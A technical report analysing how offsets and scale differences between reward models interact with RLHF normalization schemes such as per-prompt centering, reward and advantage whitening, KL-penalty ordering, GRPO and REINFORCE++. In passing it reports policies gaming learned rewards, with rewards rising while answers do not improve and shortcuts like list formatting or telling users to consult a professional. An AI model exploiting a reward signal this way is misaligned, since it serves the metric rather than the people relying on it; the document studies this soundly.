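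An arbitrary offset can affect a comparison of reward models. Two models with identical score gaps within every prompt give the same expected gradient, but if one has offsets that vary more between prompts, batch centering leaves its gradient noisier, and Adam will make slower progress at the same learning rate. The effect could be substantial, given how much of the variance Modrzejewski and Radzikowski traced to differences between prompts. The information they found in these offsets helps when selecting the best answers from a pool, but it is only noise for a policy gradient, because a policy has to answer whatever prompt it receives.

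Centering by prompt removes b(x) exactly, in every sample. It requires several answers to each prompt, and the baseline is noisy when there are few. If the scores for a prompt have variance σ² and there are K answers, the leave-one-out advantage has variance σ²K/(K − 1), which is twice σ² with two answers and 1.14 times σ² with eight. Subtracting the mean of the whole group, including the answer being scored, multiplies the leave-one-out advantage by (K − 1)/K, which is why the table shows 0.5 instead of 1. This factor is the same for every reward model, so it does not bias a comparison.

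*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) says that a mean of about zero on every prompt helps to stabilize training across prompts, which fits this account. Zhu and colleagues point out that subtracting any weighted average of a group's scores removes the prompt's offset, as long as the weights add up to 1. Their weights grow with exp(r/τ), where τ is a constant, so a very small τ amounts to subtracting the best score in the group. These weights depend on the reward scale, because doubling the scores has the same effect on them as halving τ. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by first normalizing the scores within each group.

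PPO's value network is a learned baseline. It takes the prompt and the answer so far as input, so it can learn a different offset for each prompt from one answer at a time. The proof also covers a baseline that depends on earlier tokens, because the probabilities of the next token also add up to 1. But the network has to learn the offsets first. In OpenAI's 2019 code, its output layer started at zero, which was reasonable because the code had already given the rewards a mean of zero. For a reward model with an average score of 4.8, the same starting point would be off by 4.8 on average.

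Such an error distorts the advantages of later tokens most. The code of verl, an open-source library for this kind of training, shows the usual calculation. A token's advantage is its reward plus the next token's predicted value minus its own, added to a decaying sum of the same quantity for later tokens. If every prediction is too low by 5, the error cancels between neighbouring tokens and remains only at the last one, which has no successor. The decaying sum then spreads it to earlier tokens. With the decay rate of 0.95 that Huang and colleagues used, the last token's advantage is too high by 5, a token 14 places earlier by 2.4, and a token 50 places earlier by 0.4. This favours ending the answer soon, whatever the quality of the text. Predictions that are too high favour continuing. Subtracting the mean advantage over all tokens does not remove this pattern. Until the value network adjusts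 to an offset in the reward model, the offset can therefore push the policy towards shorter or longer answers.

### Offsets added at every step

The offset cancels when the reward model gives one score to a whole answer. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, warn that the cancellation fails when training rewards individual tokens or reasoning steps, because an offset can then depend on a partial answer that the policy wrote. They derive that two rewards with the same best policy under a KL penalty can differ at each step only by some function of the current partial answer minus that function's discounted average one step later. These differences largely cancel when summed over an answer.

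Adding 1 to the score of every reasoning step does not meet that condition if answers vary in length. A ten-step solution gains 10 points and a five-step solution gains 5, which encourages the policy to add steps. Subtracting a mean from every token's reward instead favors shorter answers. If 50-token answers score 4.5 at the last token and 0 elsewhere, the mean reward is 0.09 per token. Subtracting it from every token lowers the total by 4.5 points for a 50-token answer but only 2.25 for a 25-token answer. The reward whitening code that Huang and colleagues document avoids this by adding the mean back.

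A discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, also makes an offset's effect depend on answer length. With a discount of 0.99 per token, an offset of 5 on the final score adds about 3.0 to the return at the start of a 50-token answer and 1.8 at the start of a 100-token one. Stiennon and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, so an offset on the final score adds the same amount at any length.

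### A fixed score for unfinished answers

Many recipes replace the reward model's score with a fixed number when an answer breaks a rule. The 2019 code gave −1 to any text without a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens. Huang and colleagues suspect that Stiennon and colleagues did the same with summaries that lacked an end token. Huang and colleagues adopted this rule themselves because the reward model learns to score only the end token, which makes its output for an unfinished answer meaningless, and because the low score teaches the policy to finish within the length limit.

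When unfinished answers receive a fixed score of −1, an offset changes the objective because it shifts only the scores of finished answers. In the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β, adding b to those scores multiplies the odds of finishing by exp(b/β). At β = 0.05, an offset of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 7.4. Centering by prompt afterwards does not undo this, because it preserves the gaps between answers. An unfinished answer at −1 is 11 and 12 points behind two finished answers that score 10 and 11, but only 1 and 2 points behind if they score 0 and 1.

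Huang and colleagues appear to have calculated the averages for their three reward models before centering, so the averages show how much the meaning of −1 would vary between the models without it. The last column assumes that centering moves each average to exactly 0.

| Reward model | Mean score | Standard deviation | Distance from mean down to −1, uncentered | Same distance, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
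| 1B | 2.114 | 1.657 | 1.9 standard deviations | 0.60 |
| 2.8B | 0.925 | 1.361 | 1.4 | 0.73 |
| 6.9B | 4.783 | 1.912 | 3.0 | 0.52 |

Without centering, the penalty for an unfinished summary would be about twice as severe for the largest model as for the middle one. The random seed would matter even more. The 2.8B model's mean score varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.4. For a seed one standard deviation below average, the mean would be −1.46, so an unfinished summary, which scores −1, would get a higher score than a typical finished one. For a seed one standard deviation above average, −1 would be below the mean by 3.2 times the standard deviation of the scores.

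Centering removes most of this variation, but the differences in scale remain and now have the opposite effect, making the penalty mildest for the largest model. Centering also doesn't guarantee that a finished answer will score higher than an unfinished one on every prompt. In the Reddit example above, the starting policy's summary and the human reference both scored below −1, so an unfinished summary would have received a higher reward than either. Only the 2019 code, which also set the variance to 1, put −1 exactly one standard deviation from the mean for every reward model, as measured on the pretrained model's answers.

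Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the guide to PPO in the TRL library, recommends subtracting a fixed penalty from an unfinished answer's score instead of replacing the score, and uses a penalty of 1 in its examples. A constant offset then cancels, because it shifts finished and unfinished answers equally, but the penalty is still larger relative to the scores of a reward model with a narrow spread. The method also depends on how the reward model scores unfinished text. Huang and colleagues saw negative outputs before the end token, so the real penalty for not finishing could be several points larger than the nominal one and could differ between reward models.

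### The log-sigmoid of centered scores

A nonlinear function applied to the scores makes both offset and scale matter. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, train the policy on

$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

where r_ref(x) is the same reward model's score for a reference answer to the same prompt. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to the reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that is σ(r − r_ref). They want a policy that multiplies each answer's original probability by its probability of being good, raised to the power 1/β. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies it by exp(u/β), so u has to be the logarithm of the probability of being good.

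Well below the reference, u rises almost one point for each point of score, but above the reference it levels off towards zero. Suppose people prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, the best policy multiplies the second answer's odds against the first by 10 under raw scores and by 1.01 under transformed scores. Wang and colleagues argue that a learned reward model is unlikely to distinguish two such answers reliably, so the larger shift would mostly amplify its errors.

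The two prompts from the earlier example show why the reference has to depend on the prompt. If the reference is 0 for both, the transformed scores differ by 0.38 for the answers scoring 0 and 1, but by only 0.00003 for the answers scoring 10 and 11. The policy would learn almost nothing from the second pair, although the raw gap is the same. If the reference is each prompt's mean, the transformed scores differ by 0.5 in both pairs.

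After this transformation, changing β can't correct a difference in scale. Doubling the scores roughly doubles the difference in transformed reward between answers 4 and 2 points below the reference, from 1.89 to 3.98, but shrinks the difference between answers 2 and 4 points above it from 0.11 to 0.02. A reward model with inflated scores, perhaps because of longer training, therefore stops rewarding improvements sooner.

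For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on each prompt. To estimate it, they sampled 64 answers per prompt, trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and assumed the scores were normally distributed.

They then trained policies with PPO on a 220-million-parameter reward model for each property, varying β and running each setting for 20,000 steps, which they found was enough for convergence. They compared the resulting policies with the starting policy using two judges, a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and a general language model. With both judges, the transformed scores gave higher win rates at every level of KL divergence. At matched divergences of about 18 for helpfulness and 7 for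 harmlessness, the transformed scores also produced fewer answers with very high or very low rewards. Policies trained on the transformed scores relied less on two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

Wang and colleagues had to match raw and transformed scores by divergence for the comparison to be fair. The transformation compresses the rewards, so at a shared β the penalty would have been stricter for the transformed scores. To cover similar divergences on helpfulness, they used values of β from 0.09 to 0.29 with raw scores and from 0.02 to 0.14 with transformed ones.

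In Wang and colleagues' tests on helpfulness, neither centering nor the log-sigmoid helped alone. Centering without the log-sigmoid left performance unchanged, as the baseline proof predicts for a long run. This is weaker evidence about centering's effect on noise, because PPO's value network was already supplying a baseline. The log-sigmoid without centering did worse than raw scores. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the arbitrary offsets and to a reference of 0 being too high for some prompts and too low for others.

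The transformation also changes how two reward models combine. Suppose people would prefer answer A to the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and answer B 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The raw scores have the same sum for both answers, but the sum of the transformed scores favours A by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities of being good on each property. In the experiments, the transformed sum beat the best weighted average of raw scores, by a wide margin at high divergences. However, the probabilities are only as accurate as the reward models' calibration, and multiplying them is meaningful only if both models' scores are in Bradley–Terry units.

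### A centering loss for the reward model

Developers can also reduce offsets while training the reward model by adding to its loss the penalty η(r_c + r_r)², which Eisenstein and colleagues introduced for combining several models. (Their paper prints the penalty with a plus sign in an expression to be maximized, which would reward large sums instead of penalizing them.) The penalty's derivative is 2η(r_c + r_r) for both scores, so it moves them together and pulls their midpoint towards zero. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, a guide to TRL's reward model code, recommends η = 0.01 but leaves the penalty off by default. At that weight, a pair scoring 10 and 11 adds 4.41 to the loss, and a pair scoring 0 and 1 adds 0.01.

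If a prompt has only one pair of answers, the penalty doesn't constrain the gap between their scores. With more answers, it also narrows the gaps. For example, scores of 1, 0 and −1 have a mean of zero, but only the first and last add up to zero. The other two pairs each incur a penalty, which shrinks if all three scores move closer together. The centering loss can therefore slightly change a reward model's scale as well as its offset.

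There is little evidence that the centering penalty makes a reward model more accurate, and little reason to expect it to, since accuracy doesn't depend on the offset. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, tried weights from 0 to 0.1 and left the penalty out. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) used the penalty in a 4-billion-parameter reward model for mathematical reasoning and reports better separation of good answers from bad ones, citing clearly separated score distributions. But removing prompt offsets would make distributions pooled across prompts look more separate even if the model ranked the answers to each prompt exactly as before.

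The loss sets zero at the midpoint of the answers in the preference data, not at the average of what the policy writes. This makes fixed penalties and thresholds more consistent. But a stronger policy will score above zero on most prompts, by amounts that vary, so the loss does not replace a baseline during reinforcement learning.

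## Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation

If B's scores are twice A's, B's standard deviation is also twice A's, so dividing each model's scores by their own standard deviation should put them in the same units. Whether it does depends on which values are used to compute the standard deviation and whether the KL penalty is combined with the score before or after the division.

### Where the divisor comes from

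Training code computes the divisor in several ways. In the table, r is a reward model's score for a whole answer, R is the reward of one token after the KL penalty, and A is an advantage. The mean m and standard deviation s are taken over the starting policy's answers (subscript ₀), all answers so far (₁₋ₜ) or the current batch (B).

| Method | Formula | What it removes | What can still differ between reward models |
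|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed normalization | (r − m₀) / s₀ | One shared offset and one constant factor | Prompt offsets; changes in spread as the policy moves |
| Running normalization | (r − m₁₋ₜ) / s₁₋ₜ | The same, plus part of any later change | Prompt offsets; how far scores have risen |
| Reward whitening | (R − m_B) / s_B + m_B | The overall size of the rewards | Prompt offsets; the balance between score and KL penalty |
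| Advantage whitening | (A − m_B) / s_B | The overall size of the advantages | Offsets that the baseline missed; the same balance, if the penalty is inside A |

Fixed normalization goes back to Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). In some experiments, they retrained the reward model 19 times during a single run, each time with a new random output layer. Without normalization, the reward scale could have jumped mid-run. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO code normalizes rewards in a similar way, using the mean and standard deviation from a fixed calibration dataset.

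Even with fixed normalization, equal values of β can produce different divergences. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the policies hard to compare. They therefore used an adaptive controller in some experiments, which changed β by at most 2% per update.

Running normalization adapts slowly to the policy, and its standard deviation includes the policy's own improvement. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 at every point in training while their mean climbs steadily from 0 to 4. The standard deviation over the whole history is then 1.53, because it mixes early low scores with late high ones. After normalization, the newest scores have a standard deviation of 0.65. A reward model whose average rose less during training would keep more of its spread.

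Reward whitening divides by the standard deviation of the token rewards. This differs from the standard deviation of the scores because only the last token of each answer carries the score. If answers have 50 tokens and the KL terms are negligible, scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 give token rewards with a standard deviation of 0.28. Raising the mean score to 4 increases that to 0.63. Adding the same offset to every score can therefore more than halve the whitened differences between answers. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) avoids this by standardizing the whole-answer scores in each batch.

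Whitening also changes the value network's units from batch to batch. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, used PPO's value network after training to guide word choice. If training had whitened the rewards, they could not add the network's predictions to raw rewards, because the scaling factor between the two was unknown. They therefore turned whitening off in two of their four tasks.

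Advantage whitening is the most common of these steps in PPO. Brown and colleagues note that the TRL library's documentation calls it important, and that their own alternative to PPO has no obvious equivalent to whitening.

A standard deviation estimated from a small batch is noisy. With normally distributed values, the typical error is about 12% for 32 independent answers and 2% for 1,024. Extreme scores distort it more. If 31 answers have a standard deviation of 1 and one answer scores 20 points above their mean, the batch's standard deviation is about 3.6, and dividing by it shrinks the differences among the other 31 answers to 28% of their size.

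### Before or after the KL penalty

If the code subtracts the KL penalty first and divides afterwards, the division shrinks both alike, and a reward scale c still has the effect of dividing β by c. If the code divides the scores first, their standard deviation contains the same factor c, which cancels before the penalty enters:

$$\frac{c\,r}{c\,s}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}=\frac{1}{s}\big[r-\beta\,s\,\mathrm{KL}\big].$$

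The change in behaviour from the start of the report shows the difference. It raises A's average score by 0.5 and B's by 1.0, and adds 0.6 to the KL penalty in both cases. Suppose the batch standard deviation is 1 for A's scores and 2 for B's, and the penalty varies too little between answers to affect either standard deviation.

| Order | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty first, then division | (0.5 − 0.6) / 1 = −0.1 | (1.0 − 0.6) / 2 = +0.2 |
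| Division first, then penalty | 0.5 / 1 − 0.6 = −0.1 | 1.0 / 2 − 0.6 = −0.1 |

If the penalty is applied before the division, training avoids the change under A and favours it under B, as it would without normalization. The two reward models give the same result if the division comes first.

Dividing first makes β act in units of the current standard deviation, so the strength of the KL penalty can drift during training. Suppose A's standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5 as the policy's answers become more alike. The same change in behaviour is now worth 0.5/0.5 − 0.6 = +0.4, so training encourages a change it previously discouraged. In A's original units, the penalty is half as strong. Fixed normalization avoids this drift because its divisor never changes. With a running or per-batch divisor, two reward models that begin with equal effective KL coefficients can end with different ones.

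Classic PPO code divides by a standard deviation both before and after subtracting the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues normalized the scores, subtracted the penalty, optionally whitened the rewards and then whitened the advantages. Only the score normalization, which came before the penalty, removed a difference in scale between reward models. Huang and colleagues did not normalize the spread of their scores, so the estimated 40% difference in effective KL coefficient between their 2.8B and 6.9B reward models remains unchanged after advantage whitening.

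Some algorithms keep the KL penalty in a separate loss, which has the same effect as dividing first. *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, shows that batch-level normalization leaves the best update unchanged, because it shifts and divides every advantage in the batch by the same constants. This is no longer guaranteed when the loss also contains an undivided term. For example, the version of RLOO in *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) normalizes advantages over the batch and then rescales them to a standard deviation of 0.3. If a recipe combined this with a separate KL loss, the penalty would be 3.3 times as strong, relative to the advantages, as with a standard deviation of 1.

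### How prompt offsets shrink the useful signal

A policy learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, but a batch-wide standard deviation also includes differences between prompts. Since the two variances add up, dividing by the batch's standard deviation multiplies the within-prompt spread by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{within-prompt variance}+\text{between-prompt variance}}}.$$

Suppose two reward models agree on every comparison between answers to the same prompt, and both have a within-prompt variance of 1. The first has no between-prompt variance, so its batch standard deviation is 1, and two answers that differ by 1 point still differ by 1 after the division. The second has a between-prompt variance of 3, perhaps only from arbitrary offsets, so its batch standard deviation is √(1 + 3) = 2. Normalization therefore halves the second model's useful signal, and the same two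 answers differ by only 0.5.

The effect depends on whether the code adds the KL penalty before or after the division. If it adds the penalty afterward, the division halves the signal but not the penalty, which doubles the effective KL coefficient. If the penalty was already part of the reward, the division halves both, and their balance stays the same. The halving then acts like a smaller learning rate, which slows plain gradient ascent but is mostly canceled by Adam.

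Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured between-prompt shares of variance from 34 to 64% across six reward models. Normalizing each model's pooled scores to a standard deviation of 1 would leave a within-prompt standard deviation of 0.81 for the model with the lowest share and 0.60 for the model with the highest. At the same β, the effective KL coefficient would differ by 35% between these two models. Fixed normalization can remove a large difference in overall spread between two reward models and still leave, or even create, a difference of this size in their within-prompt spread.

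Subtracting each prompt's mean before computing the standard deviation solves this problem because it removes the offsets. In PPO, advantage whitening shrinks the signal mainly early in training, before the value network has learned the offsets.

Even without offsets, dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation preserves differences in spread between prompts. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of language models that recommend products, works out that each prompt's total squared advantage is then proportional to its share of the reward variance. A prompt whose scores have a tenth of the usual spread gets advantages a tenth as large. Two reward models with the same batch standard deviation can therefore direct training towards different prompts. The spread on a prompt may reflect how much its answers really differ, or it may be an accident of reward model training,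 such as the narrow score gaps that the standard loss tends to leave between similarly worded answers.

The same problem arises when a reward model scores segments of an answer. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards* trained such a model and found that normalizing all segment scores by one global mean and standard deviation did not produce a good policy. Scores depended on a segment's position, so early segments had strongly negative scores after normalization, regardless of their quality.

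### Ablations in PPO

Much of the practical advice on whitening comes from two sets of ablations, experiments that add or remove one component of a recipe. Both used models that are small and old by today's standards, and neither compared reward models.

In their 2023 study of PPO for chat models, Zheng and colleagues wanted to prevent a collapse in which the reward kept rising while people and GPT-4 saw no improvement in the answers. Dividing rewards by a rolling standard deviation did not help, and the training curves looked much the same with and without it. This would be expected if later steps cancel constant factors. Reward scaling did matter a great deal in the experiments with simulated robots.

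Subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation and clipping the result to a range from −δ to δ did steady the training:

$$\tilde r=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{r-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},\,-\delta,\,\delta\Big).$$

One of the thresholds Zheng and colleagues tried was δ = 0.3. If the scores are normally distributed, 76% of them fall outside the range from −0.3 to 0.3, so most answers receive exactly one of those two values. Looser thresholds let the policy move further and reach higher rewards late in training, but the researchers warn that human evaluators did not necessarily prefer the results. Even at 0.3, the reward and the divergence kept rising slowly, which the researchers took as a sign that longer training would also collapse.

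Clipping makes prompt offsets more harmful. In the earlier example, where the within-prompt variance is 1 and the between-prompt variance is 3, a threshold of 0.3 standard deviations clips scores more than 0.6 points from the overall mean. On a prompt whose average score is 2 points above that mean, 92% of answers would reach the upper limit and receive identical rewards. The policy would learn almost nothing from that prompt, however well the reward model ranked the answers.

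Normalizing and clipping the advantages had similar effects to clipping the rewards but was harder to tune. Combining tricks sometimes made training worse, because changes to the advantages and to the value network's loss interfered with each other. Zheng and colleagues therefore advise against combining such tricks and prefer to adjust the reward. PPO-max does this by standardizing and clipping the reward scores using historical statistics. These comparisons rest mainly on training curves for a single task, so they are better evidence about stability than about the quality of the final policies.

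Huang and colleagues tested reward whitening on Reddit summaries. Whitening lowered the share of summaries that GPT-3.5 preferred to the human-written references, but it also made the summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5 favours longer ones. Among summaries of similar length, policies trained with and without whitening did about equally well, so whitening seems to have changed length more than quality.

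The paper does not explain why whitening shortened the summaries, but the code suggests two possible reasons. One is that adding the mean back fully cancels the penalty on length only when the standard deviation is 1. In general, the whitened reward is

$$\frac{R}{s_B}+m_B\Big(1-\frac{1}{s_B}\Big).$$

In the earlier example of 50-token answers with an average score of 4, the mean token reward is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.63. Each token then loses about 0.05. If the code gives no reward to positions after the end of an answer, 25 extra tokens lower the total reward as much as a 0.7-point drop in the original score would.

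The other possible reason is that the value network is copied from the reward model. In this example, whitening turns a final score of 4 into a reward of 6.3, but the copied network still predicts about 4. Predictions that are too low favour short answers.

Both effects depend on the mean and spread of the scores. Two reward models that rank answers identically could therefore lead to summaries of different lengths under the same whitening code, and a judge biased toward length would rate the longer ones as better.

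### REINFORCE++

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that has no value network and is built around batch-wide normalization. The name covers two algorithms that treat the KL penalty in opposite ways.

The basic version can work with a single answer per prompt. It gives token t of an answer with T tokens the advantage

$$A_t=r(x,y)-\beta\sum_{i=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})},$$

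then subtracts the mean of all advantages in the batch and divides by their standard deviation. Here y_i is the answer's i-th token and y_{<i} the tokens before it. The penalty enters before the division, so the scale confound survives. With one answer per prompt, nothing removes the prompt offsets either, and they add both noise and shrinkage.

For tasks with automatic checks, Hu and colleagues say that the basic version of their method works best when a wrong answer scores −1 rather than 0. Normalization would make the two schemes identical if there were no penalty. But with a penalty weighted by β, changing the rewards from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 doubles their spread and so halves the penalty's strength relative to the rewards. The benefit of the symmetric rewards may come entirely from this weaker penalty.

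A variant with a baseline samples several answers per prompt, subtracts each prompt's mean, divides by the batch's standard deviation and puts the KL penalty in a separate loss. The subtraction cancels prompt offsets before they can inflate the divisor, and the division cancels any constant scale factor. Switching from rewards of 0 and 1 to rewards of −1 and 1 therefore has no effect, because the subtraction removes the difference in offset and the division removes the factor of two, although Hu and colleagues credit the subtraction with this robustness. Two reward models can still differ in how their spread is distributed across prompts, and the penalty's effective strength changes with the batch's spread.

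Hu and colleagues call batch normalization "effectively unbiased" for large batches, because its mean and standard deviation approach constants. The normalized advantage then approaches the true advantage divided by the standard deviation, so it is unbiased only up to a factor that depends on the reward model. This factor hardly matters when training on one reward model with Adam, but with a separate penalty it determines how strict a given β is.

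The table shows the paper's main results against GRPO, which divides by each prompt's own standard deviation. The last row uses the variant with a baseline.

| Test | Source of reward in training | REINFORCE++ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, chat | Learned reward model | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles | Automatic check | 62.1 | 55.7 |
| AIME-24, mathematics | Automatic check | 21.0 | 19.0 |
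| AMC-23, mathematics | Automatic check | 60.5 | 59.2 |
| MATH-500, mathematics | Automatic check | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| Five mathematics tests with Python tools, average | Automatic check | 24.1 | 22.6 |

Only the chat experiment used a learned reward model, trained on about 700,000 preference pairs. REINFORCE++ with one answer per prompt matched GRPO with four and beat RLOO with four (44.6). It also diverged much less from the reference policy than GRPO did, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the stability of batch-wide normalization. But the same β doesn't penalize divergence equally in the two methods. In units of the original scores, the penalty's weight is β in REINFORCE++ and β times the standard deviation of the prompt's scores in GRPO. If that standard deviation were 0.5, GRPO's penalty would be half as strong. The difference in divergence could come from the normalization, from this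 mismatch or from the number of answers per prompt.

The other results vary in strength. On the tool-use tests, about 70% of the average gain comes from one competition, AIME-25, and GRPO was slightly ahead on AIME-24. In a separate test of overfitting, both methods trained on 30 questions. GRPO then solved 95% of those questions and none of a new set, while REINFORCE++ solved 71% and 2.5%. REINFORCE++ reportedly solved 40% of the new questions when allowed sixteen attempts. That is exactly sixteen times 2.5%, so if both figures come from the same attempts, the model solved 12 of the 30 new questions once each and the rest never. This pattern is unlikely, which makes the 40% hard to rely on.

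Some researchers choose batch-wide statistics because they have no comparable group of answers. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) trains several models that pass work to one another. Two attempts at the same problem can give the later models different inputs, so the paper uses REINFORCE++ and normalizes across the whole batch. Using a learned reward model in that setting would reintroduce the scale confound and the shrinkage from offsets, because there would be no prompt mean to subtract.

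## Dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation

GRPO divides each prompt's scores by their own standard deviation. This removes more of a reward model's scale than a single divisor for the whole batch can. It also discards the size of the score differences between answers, and researchers disagree about whether that helps or harms training.

### What cancels

Suppose reward model B's score for every answer to prompt x is a(x)·r + b(x), where r is A's score and a(x) is a positive number that may differ from prompt to prompt. If A's scores in a group have mean m and standard deviation s, B's have mean a(x)m + b(x) and standard deviation a(x)s, so

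$$\frac{a(x)\,r_i+b(x)-[a(x)\,m+b(x)]}{a(x)\,s}=\frac{r_i-m}{s}.$$

The two models give identical advantages. Three answers scoring 0, 0.5 and 1 get advantages of −1, 0 and 1, and so do three answers scoring 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Per-prompt centering removes the prompt offset. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation removes the overall reward scale and any scale that varies by prompt, which a batch-wide divisor leaves in place.

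Group normalization preserves the relative spacing of the scores. Passing the scores 1, 2, 3 and 6 through the sigmoid function keeps their order but changes their spacing, so the advantages change from −0.93, −0.46, 0 and 1.39 to −1.37, −0.08, 0.53 and 0.92. Training now encourages the second-best answer, which previously had an advantage of 0. Group normalization therefore does not make a classifier that outputs probabilities comparable to a Bradley–Terry model, even if the two rank answers identically.

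With only two answers per prompt, the spacing disappears as well. The advantages are always 0.71 and −0.71, whether the scores differ by 5 points or by 0.001, so the reward model affects training only through which answer it prefers. Larger groups keep more information but still limit how large an advantage can be, to 2.47 in a group of eight. If one answer scores far above seven similar ones, it gets nearly that much and the other seven all get about −0.35, so the policy learns almost nothing about which of those seven are better.

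### A different weight for each prompt

Because the divisor is the same for every answer to a prompt, it rescales that prompt's whole gradient. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, write this as

$$\nabla J_x^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{\nabla J_x}{\sigma(x)},$$

where J_x is the policy's average score on prompt x and σ(x) is the standard deviation of its scores there. This is exact when the group is large enough to measure σ(x) precisely. With eight answers and normally distributed scores, the typical error in σ(x) is about 27%, so some of the weighting is random.

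Summing these gradients over prompts no longer gives the gradient of the average score. Prompts with a small spread of scores count for more than they would without the division. If a prompt's K answers do not all get the same score, their squared advantages always add up to K − 1, however little the scores differ.

If the reward is 1 or 0 and the policy solves a problem with probability p, dividing by the standard deviation makes training maximize 2 arcsin √p instead of p. This is because σ = √(p(1 − p)), and dividing the gradient of p by σ gives the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. An improvement from 98% to 99% then counts about four times as much as one from 50% to 51%. Learned scores have no equally simple formula, because their mean and spread can change independently.

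Without a KL penalty, two reward models that differ only in how their spread varies across prompts will therefore train the same policy. This is useful if the variation is an accident of reward model training, but if the variation is meaningful, the division hides an advantage of the more accurate model. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 0.1 between two answers means that people would prefer the higher-scoring one 52% of the time, and a gap of 4 means 98%. After the division, a reward model that correctly gives near-ties a small gap trains the same policy as an otherwise identical one that exaggerates the gap.

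### The KL penalty

GRPO usually adds the KL penalty to the loss after normalizing the scores, so the division does not affect the penalty. The gradient on prompt x is then

$$\frac{\nabla J_x}{\sigma(x)}-\beta\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}_x=\frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\Big[\nabla J_x-\beta\,\sigma(x)\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}_x\Big].$$

In the reward model's own units, the KL coefficient is β·σ(x). At β = 0.05, it is 0.1 on a prompt where the scores' standard deviation is 2, and 0.01 where it is 0.2. This helps when comparing reward models because the coefficient adjusts to each model's scale on each prompt. But σ(x) is measured on the current policy's answers, so the penalty weakens in raw units as those answers become more alike.

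In the earlier example of two equally likely answers, with a score gap of 1 and β = 0.5, the best policy under the ordinary objective gives the better answer 88% of the time. Under group normalization with very large groups, the penalty never balances the reward at that β. As the better answer becomes more common, σ(x) shrinks, the division enlarges what remains of the reward gradient, and the policy ends up giving the better answer every time. β would have to exceed about 1.5 to prevent this. With groups of eight, the policy settles at about 99.3%, because by then most groups contain eight copies of the same answer and produce no advantage. Under group normalization, a score gap of 0.001 would lead to the same policy as a gap of 1.

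If the code instead subtracts the KL penalty from each score before normalizing the group, the reward scale still changes the effective KL coefficient, as it does with a batch-wide divisor.

### Arguments against dividing

The best-known objection to this division is that it gives more weight to problems the policy almost always or almost never solves, because their scores have a small standard deviation. The paper that introduced Dr. GRPO recommends leaving the division out for this reason. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, a study of common techniques for training reasoning models, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the name "difficulty bias" to that paper.

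The bias is relative to the original objective. In the simplified model that Ge and colleagues analyse, a problem's gradient shrinks at least as fast as p(1 − p) as p approaches 0 or 1. Dividing by √(p(1 − p)) slows this decline but does not reverse it, so nearly solved problems still produce smaller expected gradients than half-solved ones.

Small groups also limit the bias when rewards are 1 or 0, as with an answer checker. With eight answers, the most lopsided group that still produces a gradient has one correct answer or one wrong one. Ge and colleagues calculate that the division can raise such a group's weight by at most a factor of 1.5 relative to an evenly split one. Learned scores have no such limit. A reward model can give eight answers scores that differ by 2 points on one prompt and by 0.02 on another, so the bias could be severe.

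A second concern is that the division amplifies noise on prompts whose answers are similar in quality. Suppose a reward model's error on each answer has a standard deviation of 0.2. Errors account for 4% of the variance in scores on a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and 94% where it has a standard deviation of 0.05. After the division, both prompts get the same total squared advantage, although the policy learns almost nothing from the second except the reward model's errors. Without the division, the second prompt's total would be about 4% of the first's.

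Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, give evidence that low-variance prompts are poor training material. They train language-model agents on puzzles, navigation, mathematics and other tasks. They prove that, without the division, a prompt's task gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards. When the researchers sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the task gradient rose with the variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms was about the same in every group. The KL and entropy terms therefore dominate on low-variance prompts, which the researchers link to a drift towards generic reasoning that hardly depends on the prompt.

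They also trained four agents on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, each using only a quarter of the prompts in every step. The agent trained on the highest-variance quarter solved 21.1% of puzzles, compared with 11.0% for the lowest-variance quarter. They propose dropping low-variance prompts from each batch, whereas group normalization gives those prompts more weight.

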